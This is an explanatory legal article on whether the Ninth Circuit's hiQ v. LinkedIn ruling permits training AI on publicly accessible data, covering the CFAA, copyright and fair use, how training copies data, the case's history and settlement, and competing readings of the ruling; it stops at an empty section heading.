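# Does hiQ v. LinkedIn make it legal to train AI on publicly accessible data?

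## Scraping, the hacking statute, copyright and how models are trained

*hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, concerns access to computers. It does not settle whether training AI on publicly accessible data is legal, because training also involves copying web pages and using the copies, and other laws govern those acts.

The dispute predates the current wave of AI lawsuits. hiQ Labs, a small data analytics company, scraped the professional networking site LinkedIn, using an automated program to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from profiles that anyone with a browser could open. It sold employers predictions about which of their staff a competitor might recruit. In 2017 LinkedIn told hiQ to stop, citing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking statute, among other laws. hiQ sued. In *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn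 Corp.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction, an order that holds while a case is pending, which kept LinkedIn from blocking hiQ. The court thought it likely that collecting data from pages open to everyone does not violate the CFAA.

Suppose a developer collects three things to train a language model: (a) job titles from public profiles, (b) a news article that anyone can read without an account, and (c) a post that a site shows only to logged-in users. The three look much the same in a training dataset, but their legal positions differ, and the differences arise at separate stages between the web page and the finished model.

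### From web page to trained model

Much of what follows about that route comes from *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, a report on generative AI training that the U.S. Copyright Office released in May 2025 as a "pre-publication" version. The Office advises Congress and the courts, but its report binds neither. HHR Art Law's *Sneak Peak* noted in July 2025 that the Office had still not released a final version after the Trump administration fired the Librarian of Congress.

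A crawler is a program that systematically visits and downloads web pages. To get the news article, it sends the newspaper's server the same kind of request a browser sends, and the server returns the page. Many sites publish a robots.txt file that specifies which pages automated programs may visit, but compliance is voluntary. LinkedIn's file prohibited bots in general, with exceptions for a few, such as Google's search engine.

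Three bodies of law can apply to this request. They are the CFAA, contract law if the site's terms of service forbid scraping and the developer has agreed to them, as hiQ had agreed to LinkedIn's, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing access controls on copyrighted works, such as passwords or encryption. None of the three is an obvious obstacle for the openly readable article unless the terms bind the developer, but all three could apply to the post behind the login.

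Developers often download the article from an archive, without contacting the newspaper's server. Common Crawl maintains a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, and scraped collections, including Common Crawl, made up 82 percent of the weighted training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3. When a developer uses such an archive, the CFAA question concerns whoever ran the crawler, but each party that makes another copy raises a new copyright question.

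Copyright law applies directly when the developer saves scraped works to its own disks. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, building a dataset of copyrighted works "clearly" implicates the right of reproduction, so the developer needs a license or a legal defense. Deleting the files after training does not change this. Privacy law can also apply to the saved copy, because a stored profile is information about a person, and some countries regulate keeping such information even when the person published it.

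The developer then prepares the text. Filtering removes duplicates, explicit material and low-quality pages, and cleaning strips out navigation buttons and "like" counters. Cleaning sometimes also removes the author's name and the copyright notice, which may violate section 1202, a separate provision on removing copyright information. Developers also merge datasets and repeat the sources they value. The Pile, a widely used open dataset of 22 collections, contains multiple copies of documents from many of its sources, including Wikipedia.

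A program then splits the article into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It replaces each token with a number because a neural network can process only numbers. The resulting list of integers is still a copy, since the Copyright Office counts conversion into other formats as reproduction.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random. For each position in the article, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions over enough text, a network given the words "it was the age of wisdom, it was the age of" will assign a high probability to "foolishness".

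All this takes more copying, as the developer moves the dataset to fast storage and loads it into memory batch by batch. Whether the copies in memory count under copyright law depends on how long they last. The Ninth Circuit held in 1993 that software loaded into memory long enough for a technician to diagnose errors was a copy, while the Second Circuit, in New York, held in 2008 that a video buffer lasting no more than 1.2 seconds was not. This may matter little in practice, since the developer has already made several lasting copies.

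It is harder to say whether the weights themselves contain the article. OpenAI told the Office that weights are just large strings of numbers reflecting statistical relationships. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, noted that the image generator Stable Diffusion fits into 4 gigabytes, while the smallest version of the collection it was trained on takes up about 80,000. A model that small cannot store everything, but its size does not rule out memorization, a trained model's ability to reproduce passages of its training data. Researchers tested Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and found that, after "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20 percent and every later word more than 90 percent. A study of an open model, GPT-J 6B, found that it had memorized at least one percent of the Pile, a collection of over 200 million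 documents.

The U.S. Copyright Office took the middle position that a model's weights implicate copyright only where the model has retained substantial protected expression from a particular work. Early court rulings are consistent with this. A company that downloads such weights may therefore also be copying the memorized works, even if it did not train the model.

The last step is the model's output, which raises the copyright question again if a user's prompt produces a passage close to the article. A response about a named person can raise privacy questions. Some systems also fetch pages while composing a reply (retrieval-augmented generation), which starts the whole sequence again with a new request to a server.

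### The text of the anti-hacking statute

The CFAA provision at issue in *hiQ* is section 1030(a)(2)(C) of title 18 of the U.S. Code (2014). It applies to people who get information from a "protected computer" by deliberately entering a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A protected computer is one used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which in effect includes every computer connected to the internet. The parties agreed that LinkedIn's servers qualified, but disputed the meaning of "without authorization", which Congress did not define.

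The clause doesn't require the information to be valuable, secret or copyrighted, so it covers a job title as well as a novel. It also doesn't address what happens to the information afterwards. In *Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 case about a police sergeant who searched a license-plate database in exchange for money, the Supreme Court held that the neighboring phrase "exceeds authorized access" does not cover people with improper motives for obtaining information otherwise available to them. On that reading, the CFAA is of little use against a developer whose only offense, if any, is how it uses the data.

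The statute is primarily criminal and punishes violations with fines or imprisonment. It also lets a person who suffers "damage or loss" from a violation sue for compensation and a court order, subject to conditions. *Van Buren* limited these suits to technological harm, such as corrupted files, and the Ninth Circuit observed that LinkedIn had alleged none. Judges must interpret the statute the same way in civil and criminal cases, so a reading broad enough for a website to sue an unwelcome scraper would also be broad enough for a prosecutor to charge one.

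The Ninth Circuit noted that servers hosting public websites may also have areas that require authorization, and that entering those areas without it would violate the CFAA. This distinguishes the post behind the login, item (c), from the other two items.

### Reproduction, fair use and the line between facts and expression

Copyright law gives an author the exclusive right to reproduce a work. To prove infringement, a plaintiff must show ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. That test does not depend on whether the page was open to everyone. The U.S. Copyright Office warns that "publicly available" is not a synonym for "authorized" and may mean only that something is on the internet. For example, the Pile, a training dataset, included Wikipedia, whose text often carries a license for reuse, but also Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorized file-sharing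 source.

A developer who has copied protected work without a license will usually plead fair use, the defense that permits some unlicensed copying. The provision on it, section 107 of the Copyright Act in the U.S. Code, gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples. Courts then weigh four factors, which a library guide from the University of Rochester lists in short form:

1. why and in what way the copier uses the work;
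2. what kind of work it is, for example factual or imaginative;
3. how much of it the copier took, and how important that part is;
4. what the copying does to the original's value, or to the sales and licenses it could bring in.

For the news article, the first factor covers whether the developer's use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a different purpose or character from the original. The second favors the developer somewhat, because news reporting is more factual than fiction. The third looks worse for the developer, because training normally copies the entire article. The fourth is market harm, such as readers turning to the model instead of the newspaper, or the newspaper losing license fees it could have charged. No single factor is decisive, and the outcome depends on the particular use. When the Ninth Circuit listed claims that scrapers may still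 face, it cited a 2013 New York decision that a company's scraping and aggregating of news articles was not fair use.

None of this matters unless the developer copied something that copyright protects, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991) sets the test for that. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, which compiled directories for wider areas, asked to license the listings and used them anyway when Rural refused. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's 1983 directory, 1,309 were identical to Rural's, including four fictitious ones that Rural had planted to detect copying.

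Feist had therefore clearly copied, but it still won. The Court reasoned that copyright protects only what originates with an author, and nobody originates a fact. A census taker, for example, records the population but does not create it. The Court included biographical facts among those that belong to everyone. It also rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, which some lower courts had used to grant copyright in facts because of the labor of gathering them. An author can own only expression, meaning the words that present the facts or an original selection and arrangement of them. The threshold for originality is very low, so almost any paragraph that a person writes will meet it.

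A professional profile contains both facts and expression. "Accountant, 2015 to 2019" is a fact, and so are the employer's name and the dates of a degree. A career summary in the member's own words is expression, and so, as a rule, is the portrait photograph. Under LinkedIn's user agreement, members own what they post and grant the company a non-exclusive license, so the member who wrote a summary normally holds any copyright claim over it. For a photograph, it is usually whoever took the picture.

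hiQ's business ran on names, titles, work histories and skills, which are nearly all facts. A company that trains a language model normally wants the sentences. This is a large part of why *hiQ* is an awkward precedent for AI training, and it makes item (a) the developer's easiest case under copyright. Even there one complication remains: a crawler usually downloads the whole profile page, summary and photograph included, before any program picks out the job title.

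### Where a Ninth Circuit ruling binds

The Ninth Circuit hears appeals from the federal trial courts of Alaska, Arizona, California, Hawaii, Idaho, Montana, Nevada, Oregon, Washington, Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands. Its published opinions bind those courts and its own later three-judge panels until a larger panel of the same court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. Federal judges elsewhere may find an opinion persuasive but do not have to follow it. State courts may also differ, especially on their own contract and tort law.

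Federal appeals courts have split over how broadly to read the CFAA. The First Circuit held in 2001 that breaking a confidentiality agreement could amount to unauthorized access, and the Eleventh Circuit took a similarly broad view in 2010 in the case of an employee who broke database policies. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reading, and the Supreme Court agreed with it in *Van Buren* on the meaning of "exceeds authorized access". But *Van Buren* did not directly address "without authorization", the phrase *hiQ* depends on, so other circuits could still disagree about public pages.

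The limit matters in practice because publishers and authors have brought AI lawsuits in New York as well as in California. If LinkedIn sued the developer under the CFAA in San Francisco over the job titles, the developer could cite *hiQ* as the law of the circuit, to the extent that a provisional ruling can be. In Manhattan, the developer could still cite the opinion, but the judge could reject it.

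## What the Ninth Circuit decided in hiQ v. LinkedIn and how the case ended

hiQ filed the lawsuit, and LinkedIn raised the CFAA as a defense. This limited what the Ninth Circuit had to decide. hiQ wanted a judge to stop LinkedIn from blocking its bots, and for that it needed a legal claim of its own, which it took from California law. LinkedIn replied that the scraping violated the federal statute, so no state-law claim could protect it.

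### hiQ's products and LinkedIn's letter

hiQ, founded in 2012, sold two products. Keeper identified the employees whom competitors were most likely to recruit, so that an employer could offer them a bonus or better career prospects. Skill Mapper summarized the skills of a whole workforce and pointed to gaps that training could fill. Both drew on profiles that LinkedIn members had opened to everyone. Members could also restrict a profile to logged-in users or to their own contacts, but the injunction dispute concerned only the open ones.

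LinkedIn tried to keep scrapers away from the open profiles too. Its systems looked for non-human activity, slowed or blocked suspicious visitors, and stopped about 95 million automated attempts a day. According to the trial court's later ruling on the evidence, *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (Northern District of California, 2022), hiQ worked around these defenses by varying the timing of its requests, imitating human browsing and obtaining pools of IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). Even so, in the spring of 2017 hiQ was seeing ban rates of 99 percent or more.

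LinkedIn had known something about hiQ's business for years. At least ten LinkedIn representatives attended hiQ's conferences from October 2015 on, and one received an award at a conference. Meanwhile, LinkedIn was developing Talent Insights, a product similar to hiQ's Skill Mapper. After hiQ's April 2017 conference, a LinkedIn marketing director asked colleagues about the policy on blocking "(soon-to-be) competitors" and wrote that she was all for "knocking out the competition".

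About a month later, on May 23, 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop copying data from LinkedIn's servers, which LinkedIn said breached its User Agreement. LinkedIn also warned that any further access would violate the CFAA, the DMCA, California's computer crime statute and the common law of trespass. hiQ sued in June, asking for a declaration that LinkedIn could not lawfully invoke those laws against it and an order restoring its access.

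### The injunction and the 2019 opinion

On August 14, 2017, Judge Edward Chen of the federal trial court in San Francisco granted hiQ a preliminary injunction. He ordered LinkedIn to withdraw its letter, remove the technical barriers to hiQ's access to public profiles and put up no new ones.

A plaintiff who wants such an order must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. The Ninth Circuit weighs these factors on a sliding scale. If the hardships tip sharply toward the plaintiff, it can raise "serious questions going to the merits" instead of showing that it will probably win.

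hiQ qualified for this lower standard because its survival was at stake. Its chief executive testified that no viable substitute for LinkedIn's data existed, and that without it hiQ would probably have to break contracts with customers such as eBay, Capital One and GoDaddy. A financing round had already stalled. LinkedIn put its members' privacy on the other side of the scale. More than 50 million of them had at some point used a "Do Not Broadcast" setting, which keeps contacts from receiving notice of profile changes, and an employer who learned that someone was thinking of leaving might not respond with a bonus. The judges found some merit in this but doubted that people who opened their profiles to everyone expected privacy. LinkedIn itself sold recruiters a tool that alerted them to profile changes, though not to those of members who had chosen the setting.

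The judges worried that letting companies like LinkedIn decide, on any basis, who may collect public data that the companies do not own could create "information monopolies" and harm the public interest.

hiQ's main claim on appeal was tortious interference with contract. Under California law, a company may have to answer for knowingly disrupting someone else's contracts unless it has a good enough justification. LinkedIn did not seriously contest that it had disrupted hiQ's contracts with its customers. It argued that it had a legitimate business purpose, namely protecting its members' data and its investment in the site. The judges were skeptical, partly because the letter had gone out within a month of the chief executive's announcement of plans for a product with some similarities to Skill Mapper. LinkedIn therefore depended heavily on the CFAA. If hiQ's access violated the statute, LinkedIn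 argued, federal law preempted the state-law claims, meaning that it displaced them.

The appeals court first rejected this argument on September 9, 2019, in *Hiq Labs, Inc. v. Linkedin Corporation* (2019), an opinion by Judge Marsha Berzon with a concurrence by Judge Clifford Wallace. In November, the court refused to rehear the case before a larger panel, and LinkedIn petitioned the Supreme Court.

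### *Van Buren* and the order to reconsider

In 2021 the Supreme Court vacated the 2019 judgment without ruling on scraping and told the Ninth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of the Court's recent decision in *Van Buren v. United States*. The Ninth Circuit's 2022 opinion replaced the vacated one and is the one to cite.

The police sergeant in *Van Buren* was allowed to use the license-plate database, but not to run searches for money. The Supreme Court held that a person "exceeds authorized access" only by entering parts of a computer that are closed to that person, such as particular files, folders or databases.

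The Court also explained how this clause fits with "without authorization". "Without authorization" applies to outside hackers, who have no permission to enter a system at all, while "exceeds authorized access" applies to inside hackers, who have permission to enter one part of a system but enter another. For both, the Court asked whether the gates are up or down, meaning that a person either can or cannot enter the system, or a given area within it. It expressly declined to decide whether contracts and policies count as gates or only technical barriers do. The Court read the clause narrowly partly because treating every breach of a computer-use policy as a crime would make criminals of millions of ordinary people.

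The Ninth Circuit asked for new briefs, and the same three judges heard argument again in October 2021 and affirmed the injunction a second time on April 18, 2022.

### Why open pages need no authorization

The central question was whether hiQ's scraping became access "without authorization" once LinkedIn had told it to stop. LinkedIn's position was appealing because the Ninth Circuit had given the phrase its ordinary meaning, access without permission, in *United States v. Nosal* (2016), known as *Nosal II*, and LinkedIn had refused hiQ permission in writing.

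The panel first considered the ordinary meaning of "authorization," which it took to suggest that access is normally closed and that someone has admitted particular people. If a place is open to everyone and the owner turns one person away, the panel reasoned, people call that a ban, not a lack of authorization. As an example, it cited an earlier opinion that described a man's exclusion from a shopping mall as "banning." The panel allowed that this reading might be debatable, so it turned to the statute's legislative history.

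The panel concluded that the clause protects only information that a permission requirement marks as private, and it drew on the statute's history. In 1984 a House committee had compared the conduct that the bill prohibited to "breaking and entering". The original statute covered only a few kinds of computers, such as those that held national security or financial data and those that the government operated, and none of them was open to the general public. When Congress extended the prohibition to every "protected computer" in 1996, a Senate committee said the aim was to increase protection for "privacy and confidentiality". The panel also cited the law professor Orin Kerr, who had argued that a barrier such as a password gate separates closed spaces on the web from open ones.

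LinkedIn countered that in 1996 Congress had also added the word "nonpublic" to a neighboring provision on government computers but left it out of the provision at issue. It inferred that the provision at issue must reach public websites as well. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, noting the Senate committee's explanation that the word was meant to ensure that someone allowed to visit an agency's public website could still be convicted of entering its nonpublic computers. The panel concluded that this clarification about government computers did not show that Congress meant to cover private companies' public web pages.

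The panel then sorted computers into three kinds:

1. computers open to the general public, for which nobody needs permission;
2. computers that require authorization, where the visitor has it;
3. computers that require authorization, where the visitor does not have it.

Only access to the third kind can be a violation. Public LinkedIn profiles belong to the first kind. By the panel's reasoning, so do the job titles and the openly readable news article that the AI developer in the previous section collected. The post behind a login belongs to the second kind if the developer has a valid account and to the third if it does not.

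This scheme predates *Van Buren* but fits its language, in which the gates are up for visitors who have the authorization a computer requires and down for those who do not. A page that anyone can open has no gate. The panel therefore thought *Van Buren* reinforced its reading, though it acknowledged that the Supreme Court had interpreted the other clause.

The metaphor leaves some practical questions unanswered. In *Once Again, LinkedIn Can't Use CFAA To Stop Unwanted Scraping*, on his blog, the law professor Eric Goldman pointed out that the panel had not made clear whether blocking a scraper's IP addresses, as LinkedIn had done, could count as a gate, and had not discussed tests that screen out bots, such as captchas.

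The panel next drew on the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law that protects email and other electronic communications. Its prohibition on access "without authorization" is almost identical to the CFAA's, and courts tend to interpret such similar provisions the same way. In a 2002 case under that law, the Ninth Circuit had distinguished public websites from restricted ones, which require a password or a payment. The panel also quoted a House committee, which thought that people could treat a communication as open if they met no "warnings, encryptions, password requests, or other indicia of intended privacy" on the way to it. This quotation supports hiQ less than the panel's use of it suggests, because the committee's list includes warnings and hiQ had received a very explicit one, although by letter and not on the page itself. The panel did not discuss this point.

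The Ninth Circuit's last argument was the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favor of the defendant. A broad reading would have turned the CFAA into what an earlier opinion called a "sweeping Internet-policing mandate".

The panel concluded cautiously that a person "appears" to violate the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" by getting around a computer's "generally applicable" access rules, such as username and password requirements. It found it "likely" that accessing data a network generally leaves open to the public is not a violation. LinkedIn's letter applied only to hiQ, so it was not a generally applicable rule.

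### *Nosal II* and *Power Ventures*

LinkedIn relied mainly on two of the Ninth Circuit's own precedents. *Nosal II* was the easier one for the panel to distinguish. In that case, a former employee had used current employees' login credentials to enter the company's computers and collect confidential information. Those computers were plainly closed to anyone without an account.

*Facebook, Inc. v. Power Ventures, Inc.*, also from 2016, looks much more like hiQ's case. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's information from several social networks. It asked users for their Facebook usernames and passwords, collected their data and used it to send mass messages for a promotion. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP addresses, but Power got around the blocks and continued. The Ninth Circuit held that, after the letter, Power had accessed Facebook's computers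 without authorization.

hiQ had also received an individual letter and evaded technical blocks. The panel distinguished the cases by the login. Facebook required every user to register with a username and password, and Power was collecting data that lay behind that requirement. Anyone with a browser could see what hiQ collected. In *Power Ventures* itself the court had noted in passing that information "presumptively open to all comers" might be different.

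Together, the cases mean that a letter can withdraw permission on a site that requires it, but probably cannot create that requirement on a page open to everyone else. A newspaper that writes to an AI developer about articles on its open pages is in LinkedIn's position, while a social network that writes about posts behind a login is closer to Facebook's.

### What the panel left undecided

The holding is narrower than much of this reasoning makes it sound. At one point the panel wrote flatly that the concept of "without authorization" does not apply to public websites, but it held only that hiQ had raised "serious questions" about whether LinkedIn could use the CFAA to defeat a claim that was itself only "possibly meritorious". It stated that it had not resolved the dispute definitively. It also reviewed Judge Chen's decision to grant the injunction only for abuse of discretion, a deferential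 test of whether the judge's weighing of the factors was illogical, implausible or without support in the record.

The panel also considered only LinkedIn's CFAA defense. LinkedIn had said it had claims under the DMCA and for trespass and misappropriation, but it chose to rely on the CFAA for the appeal, and the panel expressed no opinion on the rest. The panel did not reach hiQ's unfair competition claim because the interference claim was enough to support the injunction.

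The panel said that companies whose data others scrape still have legal remedies, which weighs against reading *hiQ* as establishing a general right to use public data. Trespass to chattels, a tort that covers interference with someone's movable property, might apply at least where scraping causes demonstrable harm, and the panel cited decisions on both sides of that question. It said other claims, including copyright infringement and breach of contract, might also be available, and cited *Associated Press v. Meltwater*, the New York ruling against a company that had scraped news articles.

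The panel said little about contract law. It noted in a footnote that LinkedIn's User Agreement no longer bound hiQ because LinkedIn had terminated hiQ's user status, and said elsewhere that LinkedIn had not explained how it could still enforce the agreement. The panel did not consider whether hiQ had breached the agreement while it applied.

Several technology news sites reported that a US court had declared web scraping legal. Commenting on Goldman's blog, the lawyer Kieran McCarthy called this coverage "lazy, reckless, and irresponsible". He explained that the court had ruled only that scraping public data does not violate one statute in one circuit, and had not recognized an affirmative right to scrape.

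The ruling does not settle whether developers may copy public data to train AI. Under *Van Buren*, a person's motive does not turn permitted access into forbidden access. If a developer opens a public news article to train a model, that purpose does not make the visit a hacking offense, even if the newspaper would never have agreed to it. By the same reasoning, a lawful visit does not license the copying that follows. The Ninth Circuit has described the CFAA as an "anti-intrusion statute" and contrasted it with a "misappropriation statute", so a favorable ruling under the CFAA does not decide what the developer may do with the article afterwards.

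hiQ ran a proprietary predictive algorithm on the scraped profiles and sold the output. The panel described this in its account of the facts. When weighing hardships and justifications, it counted hiQ's interest in continuing the business, and its customers' benefit from it, in hiQ's favor. It did not rule on whether running the algorithm on the data was itself lawful.

### The contract ruling of 2022

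By the time of the 2022 opinion, hiQ had been out of operation for about three years. It had wound down in 2018 and kept servers running into 2019 only to complete existing contracts. hiQ blamed the uncertainty LinkedIn had created, although the trial record showed that it had less than six months of cash left before the letter arrived. The Ninth Circuit had worked from the record as of 2018 and left LinkedIn's motion to end the injunction to Judge Chen. He dissolved the injunction on August 1, 2022, less than four months after the Ninth Circuit upheld it in April, because hiQ no longer had an ongoing business.

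LinkedIn had meanwhile filed counterclaims, and its contract claim was the strongest. hiQ had accepted the User Agreement when it bought advertising and subscriptions on LinkedIn, and it had known since at least 2015 that the agreement prohibited scraping. Both companies asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial on points where the important facts are not genuinely disputed. The court's order became public on November 4, 2022.

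hiQ argued that the agreement was ambiguous, because it prohibited scraping but also told members that others could "see, copy and use" what they shared. Judge Chen saw no conflict. A warning to members that third parties may collect their public data does not give those third parties permission to collect it by prohibited means. hiQ also argued that the ban on copying profiles was unconscionable, since every browser copies a page in order to display it. The judge answered that no reasonable user would read the agreement as prohibiting ordinary visits. He found that hiQ had breached it by scraping the site and using the data.

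That finding did not make hiQ liable for the scraping, because hiQ had two defenses that needed a trial. It argued that LinkedIn had given up its right to enforce the ban (waiver) and that LinkedIn's conduct had led hiQ to rely on its tolerance (estoppel). Some LinkedIn employees may have known about the scraping as early as October 2014, and LinkedIn took no legal steps for years while its staff attended hiQ's conferences. A jury could have concluded from this that LinkedIn had accepted the practice.

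LinkedIn did win judgment on a different breach, which involved fake accounts. hiQ had hired contract workers, whom it called "turkers", to log in to LinkedIn and confirm the identities of its customers' employees. When LinkedIn restricted their accounts, hiQ told them to create fake ones, and one of its training documents recommended using a fake email address as well. The judge held hiQ responsible because it closely controlled how the workers logged in. LinkedIn had not known about the workers before the lawsuit, so it could not have waived its rights. It did not have to prove measurable harm, because California law allows nominal damages for breach of contract.

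In this ruling, the judge granted LinkedIn's motion on its contract claim only for the fake accounts. On the automated copying of public profiles, the part that resembles the collection of AI training data, he found a breach but left liability for trial. Accounts of the ruling often overstate what LinkedIn won. For example, *As Everyone Expected Years Ago, hiQ's CFAA Wins Don't Mean It Can* (2022), on Eric Goldman's blog, reported that the judge had granted the motion on the contract claim, without limiting this to the fake accounts.

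The judge did not decide whether the scraping had violated the CFAA. hiQ had argued that LinkedIn's claim came after the statute's two-year limit, citing 2014 emails among LinkedIn employees. *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping* (Neuburger, 2022) explains that those employees were neither top executives nor members of the legal department, so it was open to dispute whether their knowledge counted as LinkedIn's. The judge left that question for trial as well.

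hiQ fared badly on its own claims. The judge gave LinkedIn summary judgment on tortious interference and unfair competition. The interference claim was the one that had supported the injunction in the Ninth Circuit, so the "serious questions" of April had become a loss by November. He also sanctioned hiQ for losing evidence, since it had let the cloud accounts that held its scraping records lapse.

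### The agreed judgment of December 2022

The trial never took place. The companies reached a confidential settlement and, on December 6, 2022, filed hiQ Labs and LinkedIn's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Consent Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2022). The court approved it two days later, according to the law firm Proskauer.

The judgment awards LinkedIn $500,000. It permanently bars hiQ, its officers and employees, and others acting with them from copying LinkedIn data by automated means without written permission, whether or not they are logged in. It also bars them from using fake accounts or building a commercial service on the platform without permission. The ban on copying therefore covers the public profiles that the 2017 injunction had opened to hiQ.

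hiQ had to delete code as well as data. The deletion order covers all LinkedIn member profile data, all software designed to access LinkedIn, and all software designed to use data from it. An exhibit names the source code repositories and databases to destroy, among them collections called "riskmodel", "cv_model" and "model_data_archive".

The judgment forbids the use of hiQ's algorithms in software that collects or analyzes LinkedIn data, and requires hiQ to delete code built to use such data. It has no separate clause requiring hiQ to delete its algorithms, although ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn Wrapped Up* (2022), a law firm's summary, reported that hiQ had to delete them too. The judgment's terms probably left little of Keeper or Skill Mapper. An AI company would have reason to worry about similar terms, because they apply to the tools that a company builds on scraped data. But hiQ agreed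 to these terms, so no judge had to decide whether the law required them.

hiQ also made concessions on the law. It agreed that LinkedIn had established its liability for trespass to chattels and misappropriation. On the CFAA the wording is weaker: LinkedIn "may establish" liability, on the basis of hiQ's data collection practices and its use of fake accounts to reach password-protected pages. The reference to data collection practices seems to include the scraping of public profiles, which the Ninth Circuit had thought probably lawful under the CFAA eight months earlier.

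As ZwillGen noted, these concessions set no precedent because they are terms of an agreement between two companies. LinkedIn called the outcome a "final, decisive victory" and an "important legal precedent". *What Recent Rulings in 'hiQ v. LinkedIn' and Other Cases Say About*, an article by Farella Braun + Martel, a firm that had represented hiQ, countered that the settlement left the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA untouched. That is correct, though the firm had an interest in saying so.

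## Three readings of what the ruling means for AI training

hiQ sold predictions about which employees might quit, and the Ninth Circuit had no reason to think about language models. Anyone who cites the ruling in a dispute over AI training therefore has to extend it, and people do so in three ways. The open-data reading is that public data is free to take, so training on it is lawful. The access-only reading is that the court answered one question, whether opening a public page is a hacking offense, and that copyright, contract and privacy law each need a separate answer. The weak-precedent reading is that even this one answer is shaky, because it was provisional, binds a single circuit and came before hiQ lost on contract.

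### The open-data reading

The crudest reading appears in headlines. When the 2022 opinion came out, Gizmodo's *The Courts Make It Clear* reported that the court had found scraping personal data from a public website "totally, entirely legal". The law firm Morgan Lewis' blog post *Data Scraping Deemed Legal in Certain Circumstances* (2022) has a qualifier in its title but opens by saying that scraping "is deemed legal if the information is publicly accessible on the internet". Neither sentence mentions that the court was interpreting one statute.

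A more serious version starts from the Ninth Circuit's warning that letting companies like LinkedIn decide who may "collect and use" public data could create "information monopolies". McCarthy (2023), in *After hiQ Labs, Is Scraping Public Data Legal*, thought it not unreasonable for lawyers to take this passage as an invitation to look for an affirmative right to scrape. The word "use" matters most to AI developers, because a right only to collect text would not let them train a model on it.

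The passage is weak support for a right, however. The judges were weighing the public interest for a preliminary injunction, not defining anyone's entitlement to data. Attempts to turn the idea into a legal claim had also failed by the time McCarthy wrote. The trial court dismissed hiQ's own antitrust claims because hiQ had not properly identified the market that LinkedIn allegedly monopolized. *Crowder v. LinkedIn* was a class action that challenged LinkedIn's technical barriers against scrapers, among other practices. The court was not persuaded that LinkedIn had any duty to share its data, and dismissed the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to refile. In December 2025 Alex Reese, a lawyer at a firm that had once represented hiQ, was still wondering whether "a creative plaintiff" would find a workable theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *LinkedIn’s War Against Bot Scrapers Ramps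 Up as AI Gets Smarter* (2025).

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights nonprofit, makes a much stronger case. It argues the access and copyright questions separately, in two friend-of-the-court briefs filed in different lawsuits. Outsiders file these briefs to advise judges.

EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) makes the access argument in support of the AI company Perplexity against Amazon. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop on a user's behalf, and Amazon had sued under the CFAA to keep Comet off its site. The groups that joined the brief include EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds AI models and releases them openly, the browser maker Mozilla, and the Alliance for Responsible Data Collection, which promotes access to public web data. The brief relies on *hiQ* for the rule that only someone who gets around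 an authentication gate enters a computer "without authorization". Most Amazon product pages have no such gate.

EFF then warned that if a site owner's stated wishes were enough to make a visit illegal, companies would use the statute against competitors, as they had already tried to do with price comparison sites. Useful scraping would suffer too. Google Search and the Internet Archive both depend on crawlers. Reporters at ProPublica scraped Amazon's product listings and found that its ranking hid the best deals from many customers. Economists who used scrapers on Airbnb found that hosts were 16 percent less likely to accept guests with distinctively African American names. These are good reasons not to apply an anti-hacking law to open pages. They apply less to training, because the reporters and economists wanted facts, while a developer of language models also wants the wording.

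EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) makes the copyright argument without citing *hiQ*. EFF filed it in August in a San Francisco lawsuit that authors brought over the training of language models. Its co-filer, Chamber of Progress, is a technology industry coalition, and many of its partners develop generative AI. The brief argues that training is a transformative use, as several courts have held, and that copyright law targets copies, not competition. For example, the novelist Naomi Novik learned her craft by writing fan fiction, then published fantasy novels that presumably competed with the books she had learned from.

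EFF also addressed licensing as an alternative to scraping. It cited a study finding that at least 64 percent of the large language models published from 2019 to 2023 used data from Common Crawl. To license such a collection, a developer would have to find and negotiate with the owners of pages that others scraped more than a decade ago. EFF thinks only a few very large companies could afford that, so a licensing requirement would itself concentrate power over information. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about monopolies, but its concern was LinkedIn rather than AI companies.

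Together the two briefs make the best case for training on public data, and that case depends mostly on the second. If the fair use defense fails, *hiQ* does not protect the developer, because visiting a page lawfully is no defense to copyright infringement. The open-data reading therefore assumes that copying for training is fair use, which *hiQ* does not establish.

The point about ownership is also weaker outside social media. LinkedIn could not claim its members' career histories as its own, but a newspaper usually owns the articles on its site. Even on LinkedIn, a member's career summary belongs to someone other than the company, so a developer who relies on this point faces many possible plaintiffs instead of one.

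Some sellers of scraped data are more cautious than the headlines. The legal strategist at Zyte, a web scraping company, wrote that the legal foundation of gathering data for AI training is "being tested right now", and advised developers to assess risks and keep an audit trail (Daruwalla, in *What AI Builders Need to Know About the Training Data Copyright Debate*).

### The access-only reading

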